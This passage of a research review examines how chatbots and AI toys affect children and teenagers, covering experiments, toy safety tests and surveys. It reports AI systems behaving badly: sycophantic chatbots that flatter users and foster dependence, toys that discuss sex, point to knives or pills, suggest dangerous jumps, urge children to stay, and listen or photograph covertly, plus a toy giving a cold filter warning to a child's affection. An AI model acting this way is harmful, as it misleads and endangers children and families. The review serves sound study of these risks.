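The parents tended to treat the teenagers' problems as temporary and superficial, while ChatGPT and Gemini were so accommodating that they sometimes reinforced a teenager's most extreme reading of events. The best-rated answers accepted the teenager's feelings but challenged her view of the situation, then suggested clear steps and even wording she could use. So teenagers do not simply prefer the adviser that agrees with them most. However, saying they would probably use a piece of advice does not show that they would actually send the message or end the relationship.

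Charles, Sauer and colleagues (2026) asked about an imaginary action in *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*. At an Australian school, 224 students with an average age of 16.8 played characters with problems such as cyberbullying. Each student used two chatbots, one that accepted typed questions and one that offered menus. Both recommended links to real support services. The typed version understood free text but gave only prewritten replies, so it was much more limited than ChatGPT.

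With each chatbot, 63% of students reported that their character had clicked a link. Letting students type in their own words did not change this percentage or how much they trusted the chatbot. Students who reported clicking trusted the chatbots more. Their average trust in the conversational one was 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.14 among those who did not report clicking. But trust may not have caused the clicking, since students answered the trust questions afterwards and may have thought better of a chatbot whose link they had used.

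Role-play may also overstate what students would do for themselves, because it is easier to send a fictional character to a helpline than to contact one. Only 39% said they were likely to seek help outside their family and friends when something worried them, though this question differed from the role-play one.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), adults entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they chose to give. If teenagers are similar, the ratings in the experiments on friend-like chatbots and dating advice could overstate how much a chatbot changes what they do.

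The geometry experiment by González-Oliveras and colleagues remains the clearest sign that a machine can change a teenager's mind. The robot persuaded most students even though it had no relationship with them.

### How a relationship might strengthen advice

Many researchers worry more about the effect of hundreds of conversations with a chatbot than about the effect of one. In the proposed mechanism, repeated contact makes people feel close to a chatbot, and agreeable replies strengthen that feeling. People who feel close to it disclose more, which lets it tailor its advice, and they give that advice more weight because it seems to come from someone who knows them. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for most of them comes from adults.

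**Repeated contact and closeness.** Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people felt a stronger bond after a week with a friend-like chatbot than with a more neutral one. Contact alone may not be enough, since closeness faded in the study that Heyselaar cites. Longer trials are no more conclusive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or word games, and examined how anthropomorphism contributed to any social effects. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which found no significant effect from the type of chatbot use people were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

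No comparable trial with minors appears to exist. Research on children's relationships with machines has mostly used robots. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes a project with eight- and nine-year-olds that found that communication was crucial to forming a relationship with a robot. *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* (Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues, 2025) studied 147 children aged 5 to 12 because it was still unclear how such relationships develop as children grow up.

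**Agreeable replies.** Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters people or takes their side regardless of the facts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which adults discussed a conflict with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were keener to use it again than those who used a less agreeable one. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is good experimental evidence that agreement can affect what people intend to do as well as what they like.

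The effect may build up with repeated use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through repeated discussions of personal dilemmas. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. Given the choice, most picked it over more balanced versions because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. For minors, the nearest evidence is mixed. The young adolescents preferred a warm and affirming chatbot, but the teenagers with dating problems rated advice that challenged them highest.

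**Closeness and disclosure.** In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 participants do a text version of an exercise designed to make strangers feel close. The AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Knowing that the partner is a machine therefore seems to remove its advantage, at least at first. A chatbot's conversational style can also affect disclosure. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* cites work by Komura and Nomura in which two dialogue styles led users to write about themselves differently, though many other measures did not differ.

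Bethel's experiment and the interviews about Robovie suggest that children are somewhat willing to confide in a robot after a few minutes with it. Neither study varied how close the child felt to the robot, so they cannot show that closeness leads to disclosure.

**Closeness and the weight of advice.** The link between closeness and the weight of advice matters most, and the evidence on it is thin even for adults. In a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), 2,302 adults each had a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot and answered further questions two to three weeks later. Three-quarters of those who received advice reported following it. That is a high figure for one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, but it relies on self-reports, and people may have been planning to do some of these things anyway. In the charity experiment,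 where researchers could see the decision, advice made no difference.

Some research suggests that children's attachment to a character affects how they respond to it. Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research* describes three studies of an interactive version of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer. Children who knew Dora better answered her questions faster, and their feelings of friendship helped to explain how well they did on a learning task. They also talked more about maths when she responded to what they said. Learning sums from Dora differs from taking her advice about a friend, so these findings are only indirect evidence of how children respond to a character's advice.

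As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given minors a chatbot for several weeks and measured whether they became more likely to follow its advice. Hopelab's *We still have time* describes a review of all 82 peer-reviewed studies of adolescents' AI use published between 2020 and 2025. Most were about education, fewer than 15% addressed mental health, and fewer still looked at companionship. A direct test would randomly assign teenagers to a friend-like or a plain chatbot for a month, then have both chatbots give the same advice about a real decision. The difficulty is partly ethical, because researchers would be trying to make some teenagers attached to a machine in order to find out whether the attachment could be used to influence them.

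## AI toys: observed play and product tests

Toy companies already sell AI toys that introduce themselves as a child's friend. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have watched young children play with one of these toys, and consumer groups and journalists have tested many more by asking them questions.

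When a child talks to an AI toy, a microphone records her speech, software turns it into text, a language model generates a reply, and the toy speaks it aloud. Companies add guardrails, which are instructions and filters meant to keep the conversation suitable for children. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the software may transcribe the child's words incorrectly, the model may generate something unsuitable, or a filter may block a harmless remark.

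Older talking toys could fail in fewer ways. Hello Barbie, a 2015 doll, also sent children's speech to a company's servers, but software there picked the best match from thousands of prewritten lines. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) note in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that unscripted toys are more lifelike and less predictable.

### Gabbo at the children's centres

The Cambridge project, AI in the Early Years, reported its first results in March 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft AI toy from the company Curio, at children's centres in London. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help conversation. They kept the group small to study the play in detail, and focused on disadvantaged areas.

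Gabbo responded badly when children expressed feelings. When a three-year-old said they were sad, the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested carrying on with the fun. When a five-year-old said that they loved it, Gabbo reminded the child to make sure that "interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". The second reply reads like a filter's warning to an adult user, but a small child cannot tell either reply from indifference.

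Gabbo also handled pretend play poorly. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. According to Spichak, another child told Gabbo that it was time to go to sleep, and it answered that it did not sleep. With an ordinary teddy bear, the child plays both parts, so she decides whether the bear takes the present or falls asleep. A talking toy can contradict her and change the game.

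Gabbo also did not respond to interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it did not seem to be listening. Still, children hugged and kissed it and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, stressed that this might only reflect a vivid imagination. Children also hug ordinary soft toys, and the study had no comparison group playing with one, so it is unknown how much of the affection was due to the AI.

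Goodacre's larger worry is that children will tell a toy instead of an adult about their feelings. The fear is reasonable given how readily children confided in robots after a few minutes, but a session with a parent in the room can't test it. The University of Cambridge account also doesn't mention any child obeying Gabbo, taking its advice or correcting it the way some children corrected the Cayla doll. The observations therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how the toy fails in conversation but very little about whether it changes what children do.

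The researchers also surveyed people who work with young children and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. Nearly half of those surveyed did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance.

There are hardly any other observations to fill these gaps. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found only seven studies of toys for children aged five and under among 346 search results. The studies dealt with AI literacy, toy design and user experience, and the reviewers found little or no evidence about effects on education, development, mental health or privacy. These are apparently the same seven studies that Spichak dates to 2019–2022, before chatbots built on language models became widespread. Only one of the toys studied, a reading robot called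 Luka, is on sale. Most of what researchers have learned by watching young children with the current kind of AI toy comes from those 14 children in London.

### Knives, matches and long conversations

Product tests cover more toys but involve no children. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its 2025 report (Murray et al.). One, Robot MINI, could not stay online long enough to test. The group questioned the other three about dangerous objects and adult topics, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. It set the user's age to five on the two toys that had an age setting.

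| | Grok (Curio's stuffed rocket) | Miko 3 (small robot with a screen) | Kumma (FoloToy's teddy bear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised ages | 3–12 | 5–10 | None given |
| Where it said to find dangerous objects | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
| Adult topics in short exchanges | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
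| Adult topics in long conversations | Kept to its limits | Could not hold a long conversation | Discussed sex explicitly |

Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. A parent might well tell a child which drawer the plastic bags are in, though the parent can also see who is asking and fetch the bag. Kumma said where to look for knives but also advised asking an adult for help with them.

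Kumma's sexual content was a much worse failure. When testers raised a sexual topic in a long conversation, the bear went into increasing detail and introduced further topics they hadn't mentioned. By default it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had acknowledged three months earlier that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Miko 3 avoided this problem because it forgot almost everything from one question to the next. Forgetting makes a toy a poorer companion, but a company that gives its toy a better memory has to make sure the guardrails hold throughout long conversations. The problem is not inevitable, since Grok's limits held in PIRG's long conversations.

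Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to use the words that triggered Kumma's failures. Unprovoked failures are more worrying in this respect, even when the content is mild. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then chatted about the game. This happened to several testers who had asked for something else.

The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so a toy that behaves well in one test may still fail in the next. PIRG describes its published answers as "simply a sample". These answers show that a toy can say a particular thing, but not how often toys fail.

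### What the 27% counts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, published its *AI Risk Assessment* in January 2026. Its researchers tested three toys (Miko 3, a plush alien called Grem, and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu) using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children because of content such as self-harm, drugs, risky advice or unsafe role-play.

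The 27% is the share of replies to adult testers, not the share of toys that failed or of children who heard something harmful. It depends heavily on what the testers chose to ask. The assessment's key findings give the percentage but not the number of replies it is based on.

Common Sense Media contrasts this figure with its own poll, in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. It concludes that the actual rate is much higher. SSRS, a survey company, describes the sample as 1,004 parents of children aged 0 to 8, so these children were mostly younger than the ones the testers pretended to be. The two figures also measure different things, since the poll counts parents and the tests count replies.

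The rate of inappropriate replies in everyday play is probably far below 27%. If it were 27%, and each reply carried the same independent risk, a child would have a 96% chance of hearing at least one inappropriate reply within ten. Nearly every family that owned such a toy would have encountered one on the first afternoon, and almost all the parents would have had to miss it. Parents do miss things, though, and a third of those whose children used the toys were unsure whether anything inappropriate had come up. Miko 3 does not provide transcripts.

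The individual transcripts are more useful than the percentage because readers can judge whether a child would say what the tester said. Bondu explained a slang term for cannabis to a user whose stated age was six, but few six-year-olds would ask about it. The most troubling result in the assessment came from Miko 3. A tester posing as an eight-year-old told the robot about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested several places, some of them high enough for a jump to kill a child, and added a reminder to be safe. Plenty of eight-year-olds could ask that question, and the reply was advice about what to do rather than information about where something is kept.

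When a tester made a series of statements about self-harm, Bondu responded appropriately and flagged the conversation for parents. In the next exchange, however, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging it.

Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) quotes Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, complaining that companies have not tested the toys realistically on children. He is right, but his own organisation's assessment has the same limitation. Common Sense Media found features that might make a child dependent on a toy, but did not observe any child who became dependent.

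### Friendship and goodbyes

The toys in PIRG's 2025 test presented themselves as friends from the start. Kumma called itself the user's "best AI friend" in its default greeting, and Miko 3's box contained a card addressed to "best buddy".

Murray and colleagues then tested how the toys responded when a tester tried to leave. When a tester asked whether they could go now, Miko 3 displayed a frightened face, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if the tester left, it said "very sad". Grok sometimes answered "Oh, no. Bummer" and proposed doing something fun together, but at other times it said a cheerful goodbye. Kumma did not try to keep the testers and reminded them that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk.

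When a tester said "I want to play with my friends", Miko 3 started a nursery-rhyme video. PIRG could not tell whether the company had designed this response to draw children back. The robot may have processed the word "play" as a command, but a four-year-old leaving the room might stop to watch either way.

Nobody has measured how often children give in when a toy asks them to stay. The Cayla doll mostly failed to persuade children to open a forbidden box, but children would probably be easier to persuade to stay for another game, which is fun and breaks no rule. When a tester with a stated age of six ignored the Bondu toy, it sent several follow-up messages, and in a conversation about overuse it insisted "I'm real as your friend". Common Sense Media points out that when free use is limited, a child's attachment to a toy puts pressure on parents to pay for a subscription.

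The Cambridge researchers found Gabbo too cold when it answered a child's "I love you" with a notice about guidelines, while Common Sense Media found Miko 3 too warm when it told an adult tester that their chats made it "so happy". A company that looked only at product tests might filter out affectionate talk and end up with a reply like Gabbo's. Dezeen (2026) reports that Jenny Gibson, who led the Cambridge study with Goodacre, advises designers to work closely with child development experts, children and families. Children would expose this kind of mistake quickly because they say "I love you" to toys unprompted.

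### Answers a child might believe

Testers mostly look for forbidden topics, but a toy can also influence a child with an ordinary answer that is wrong or contested. Bondu told a tester that iron was the most abundant element in the Milky Way with a two-digit atomic number, but the correct answer is neon. Hardly any child would notice this mistake, so it would not reduce her trust in the toy the way an obvious one, such as calling a ball a shoe, might.

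All three toys that Murray and colleagues tested would discuss religion. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, called the Bible "a mix of history and imagination". Parents would be divided over that answer, and the toy has no information about which view a child's family holds.

A toy's answers to political questions can reflect where its language model was made. Spichak describes Miiloo toys that run on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and reprimand children who ask why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, calling the remark "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful". A child who hears this learns that some adult disapproves of the question, whatever she thinks of the politics.

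The toys' frequent glitches may partly protect children. A child has good reason to doubt a toy that mishears her and confuses her with her father, and preschoolers stop believing machines that keep making mistakes they can see. Better speech recognition would remove many of those mistakes without making the toy's answers about the galaxy any more accurate.

### The tests of autumn 2026

PIRG repeated its tests in 2026 with seven toys. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that two of them gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects: the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three. The guardrails on both weakened as conversations went on, as Kumma's had the year before. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley,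 2026) adds that a third toy, Ebloma's ILY yeti, guided testers to batteries and plastic bags.

PIRG's two out of seven is a share of toys and Common Sense Media's 27% is a share of replies, so the figures can't be compared. PIRG also did not pick its seven toys at random from those on sale. The retested toys gave the most informative results. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, while Alilo's bunny failed for the second year running. Manufacturers can evidently fix the problem, at least well enough to pass PIRG's retest, but not all of them do.

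Some of the new findings were about surveillance. Curio's Grok and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The pet also took photos unexpectedly, even in a mode meant to prevent this.

NBC News ran its own tests that November. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that a plush cat from Contixo, advertised for children aged three and up, described historical atrocities in graphic detail. The failure was that the toy did not adapt its answers to young children. Its facts appear to have been broadly accurate, and a history teacher might cover the same events with sixteen-year-olds.

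### How makers and retailers responded

PIRG had asked OpenAI why toy companies could use its models when it did not allow children under 13 to use them directly. OpenAI replied that its policies require those companies to keep minors safe and that it monitors for violations. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking the rules after the 2025 report came out. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, and The National (2025) reports that it changed the bear after an internal safety audit. PIRG's 2026 result suggests that the changes worked.

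Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". Eleven months later, PIRG judged that any changes Alilo had made were not enough.

Curio defends its toys by saying that parents are in control. In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, the company says it obtains parental consent before processing any data and keeps transcripts for only 90 days. PIRG found Curio's transcripts reasonably accurate and easy to read, so a parent who reads them can check what Grok has been saying. Miko's controls were much weaker. Its app showed 19 minutes of use in a week when testers had used the robot for over an hour, and a 30-minute daily limit, which required a paid subscription, did not stop the robot.

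Retailers acted faster than most manufacturers in late 2026. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the Contixo cat from their online stores after NBC contacted them. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's also pulled products that PIRG had flagged. On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, many promoted for three-year-olds in listings that gave the age range as 16 to 18.

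Amazon at first replied that it required sellers to comply with the law. By early December it had removed toys from at least eight brands. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company's new position that brands selling AI toys need advance approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Amazon had not explained how it would decide which toys to approve. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that eBay had not done the same. A California law will temporarily ban sales of these toys.

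Amazon removed Curio's and Miko's toys along with those from GoLabs and Alilo, although PIRG's tests had found large differences between them. The decision shows only that Amazon no longer wanted to sell the toys in the weeks before Christmas, but Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, said it demonstrated that AI toys are dangerous.

### Language practice and other claimed benefits

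Companies sell AI toys largely as learning aids, and most parents want their children to learn from them. In Common Sense Media's poll, 70% of parents said it was very or extremely important that such a toy help their child learn. Only 22% wanted it to be a companion, and 56% specifically did not.

Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought that AI toys could help children develop communication skills. One parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on a consultation with early-years workers, also describes a possible role for the toys in language, and reports fears about privacy and safeguarding. These views are expectations, since most of the people who held them had not seen a child learn anything from an AI toy.

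There is some evidence that related technology helps children learn. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which an AI chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. Dana Suskind, a paediatric cochlear implant surgeon at the University of Chicago, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot. But those pupils had a defined task and could already talk. The toys also use general-purpose chatbots, and researchers cited by PIRG say education needs more specialised systems.

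In tests, the toys have been unreliable at basic tasks. Common Sense Media found that they could tell a joke or make up a story around a child's name when the speech recognition worked, but it often failed. Some toys NBC tried switched from English to Mandarin without warning, and others had trouble spelling "apple". Speech recognition also has difficulty with children who are still learning to pronounce words. Those children might gain the most from extra practice, but Gabbo's conversations in London suggest that a toy would often reply to something the child had not said.

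Even a toy that understood every word could reduce the amount of useful conversation a child has. Suskind compares a caregiver's talk to milk for the brain and doubts that imitating such talk is enough. A toy that chats with a three-year-old while her father cooks may give her practice she would otherwise have missed, but if it tells the bedtime story in his place, she loses a conversation with someone who knows what she did that day and can tell when she is sad.

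## Surveys and case reports on adolescents and AI companions

Teenagers mostly talk to chatbots on their own phones, with no parent in the room. Researchers can rarely watch these conversations, so they ask teenagers about them. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 questioned more than 25,000 young people, but the results are hard to compare. The share who turn to a chatbot for something personal is 12% in one survey and nearly two-thirds in another, largely because the surveys asked about different things.

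### What counts as a companion

The best-known high estimate of AI companion use among teenagers comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report on 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. In April and May 2025, 72% said they had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. Teenagers could also count ChatGPT or Claude if they used them as companions, but not homework helpers or voice assistants that only answer questions.

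About five months later, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages whether they ever used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that only 64% said yes. The two surveys cannot both be right, since every companion is a chatbot, yet more teenagers reported using companions (72%) than chatbots (64%). According to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi suspects that some teenagers counted any chatbot use as companionship. Pew's finding that 59% of its teenagers had used ChatGPT but only 9% had used Character.ai supports that explanation.

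When asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 46% of teenagers in the 2025 companion survey called them a tool or program, and 33% chose at least one social use, such as practising conversation (18%), emotional support (12%) or role-play (12%). Only 9% described a companion as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious conversation. Of the teenagers who had used companions, 80% spent more time with real friends than with companions, and 6% spent less.

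*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which also arrived at 33%. The match is probably a coincidence, since many of Gallup's respondents were adults and few lived in the United States. Attitudes varied widely between countries. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Young people in the UK, the United States and Canada were among the least interested in AI, with about 20% using it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

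### Asking a chatbot for advice

Many teenagers who would not say they have an AI companion have asked a chatbot about a personal problem. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of teenagers in Pew's survey had used chatbots for "emotional support or advice". The share was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among white teenagers. *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (Hopelab, 2026) cites a Rithm Project finding that 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support.

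A team led by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research institute, has twice surveyed young people about seeking mental health advice from AI. The first survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, defined this as "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", which covers an ordinary bad day as well as an illness. The team questioned 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, according to Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*. When it questioned another 1,009 in November 2025, the share who had sought such advice had risen from 13.1% to 19.2%, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Chance is unlikely to explain the six-point rise, but the wording may have contributed, because the team asked about generative AI in the first survey and AI chatbots in the second.

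The 19.2% probably overstates how many children do this, because it includes adults. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of having sought advice were 3.65 times as high for 18- to 21-year-olds as for 12- to 14-year-olds. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 6.7, so the odds were clearly higher for the older group, but how much higher is uncertain. These surveys also describe the youngest group least well. In the first survey, only 27 of the 112 people who had sought advice were under 15.

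SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The survey counted search-engine summaries and image generators as AI, and by that definition 86% of the children used it. Of those users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI.

| Survey | Ages | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
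| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | Mental health advice from a chatbot | 19% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17 | Any social use of an AI companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
| Gallup, in Gault | 15–22 | Asking AI for advice of any kind | 68% |

The 37% is about 32% of all children surveyed, still far above Pew's 12%, even though Pew's respondents were older on average. Some of the difference may be real growth over six months, but more of it probably comes from the wording. A child who once complained to ChatGPT about her brother has discussed a personal problem but may not think she received emotional support. Only 13% of the AI users in the 2026 survey discussed such things at least weekly, and this smaller group is more relevant to the worry about long relationships with chatbots.

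### Older teenagers ask more but may trust less

Use of AI for nearly every purpose in the 2026 survey increased with age.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Have asked AI for advice about their future (AI users) | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Have discussed feelings or problems with AI (AI users) | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| Would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |
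| Would ask a chatbot first about their health or body | 9% | 11% | 19% |

The increase seems to continue into adulthood. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that one in five American adults under 30 said in February 2026 that they got emotional support from chatbots, compared with 12% of teenagers in Pew's survey the previous autumn.

Younger teenagers may trust AI companions more than older ones do. In the 2025 companion survey, 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds said they trusted the information or advice from AI companions "quite a bit" or "completely", compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Half of all the teenagers surveyed trusted it only a little or not at all.

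This is the most direct survey evidence that younger teenagers are more easily influenced by a companion, but it is fairly weak. The gap is seven percentage points in a sample of about a thousand, so the true difference could be very small. The results also include the 28% who had never used a companion. Part of the gap could therefore come from younger teenagers who expect such a product to be reliable but have never tried one, and their answers are less well founded than those of teenagers who have caught a chatbot making things up.

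Older teenagers can trust companions less and still be more willing to ask a chatbot about health. In the 2026 survey, whom children would go to first depended heavily on the subject. For schoolwork, 23% chose a chatbot, but only 5% did for feelings or personal problems, where 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. The Colombian students whom Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas tested made much the same distinction.

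A minority rely on chatbots much more heavily. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or below out of 10, 16% would turn to a chatbot first to talk about their feelings, compared with 2% of those who gave a 9 or 10. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did. The average teenager's scepticism is not very reassuring if the unhappiest teenagers are the ones who confide in chatbots.

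The survey also tested what children know about AI. It counted as wrong the 42% who believed AI can tell true things from false ones. This is a crude test, because a good chatbot often can tell them apart, though not reliably. But children who said they knew a lot about AI did barely better than the rest, so confidence is a poor sign that a teenager knows when to doubt an answer.

### What parents know

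Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in November 2025, 63% had told nobody. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, urging adults to start conversations about how young people use these tools. Young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have consulted a chatbot, probably because people in distress try several sources of help.

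Pew surveyed a parent of each teenager. Of these parents, 51% thought their child used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. Most parents (58%) were comfortable with their child getting help with schoolwork from a chatbot, but only 18% were comfortable with emotional support or advice. That share rose to 30% among parents in the poorest households. McClain and colleagues do not explain why, but these families may find it harder to pay for a therapist.

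Pew and Common Sense Media both reached children through their parents, who had to agree to the survey. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents may not admit to it in a questionnaire sent through a parent's email, so the true figures for private uses could be higher.

### Whether the advice is good, and whether teenagers follow it

Nine in ten of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice said the advice was somewhat or very helpful, but their ratings do not establish that it was sound. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" (OPB, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). ChatGPT could not know how the test would go, but a reassuring answer would have felt helpful anyway. In the experiments on sycophancy, adults likewise trusted the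 agreeable chatbot more, even though it made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

The surveys provide even less evidence on whether teenagers do what a chatbot suggests. The closest is a question in the 2025 companion survey about whether companion users had applied social skills in real life after practising them with a companion. Among these users, 39% named at least one skill, most often starting conversations (18%). That 39% is about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed, but in answer to another question, only 18% of all teenagers said they used companions to practise conversation or social skills. Because the answers differ so much, neither question is a reliable measure of behaviour.

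There is better evidence that teenagers prefer a chatbot to a person for some serious conversations. A third of companion users had discussed something important with a companion instead of a real person. Most had done so rarely, and 4% did so frequently. A teenager who does this could be influenced by the chatbot's opinion before she hears anyone else's, though the survey did not cover what she did afterwards.

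### Loneliness and chatbot use

Lonely children use AI more often. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Among AI users, 45% of those who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever felt lonely. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend.

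Daily AI use and loneliness may be linked because lonely teenagers look for company in a chatbot, or because time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. A third factor, such as age, could also affect both. Teenagers use AI daily more often than 9- to 12-year-olds do, so if they are also lonelier, daily users would be lonelier on average even if AI had no effect on loneliness.

The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, found a similar pattern with more serious problems in a survey of 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17, according to OPB. Nearly two-thirds used AI both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. Those who turned to AI in emotional distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, cautioned that the survey cannot show which came first. Some of the attempts may have happened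 before the child had used a chatbot.

Researchers have to question the same teenagers repeatedly to find out whether loneliness or heavy chatbot use comes first. If lonely teenagers seek out chatbots, loneliness in the autumn should predict heavier use in the spring among those who started with equal use. If chatbots make teenagers lonelier, heavy use in the autumn should predict a later rise in loneliness. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with different children each time, so it will show how habits change across the country but not how any one child changes.

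Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that young people with worse mental health seek help from AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. If this is right, the average effect on teenagers could be small while the effect on those who were already struggling was serious. But preliminary data are weak evidence, and even when researchers follow the same teenagers over time, they can mistake the effect of another factor, such as a parents' divorce, for the effect of a chatbot. At the end of October 2026, Maheux's team was close to publishing a study of middle-school pupils in one state.

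### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

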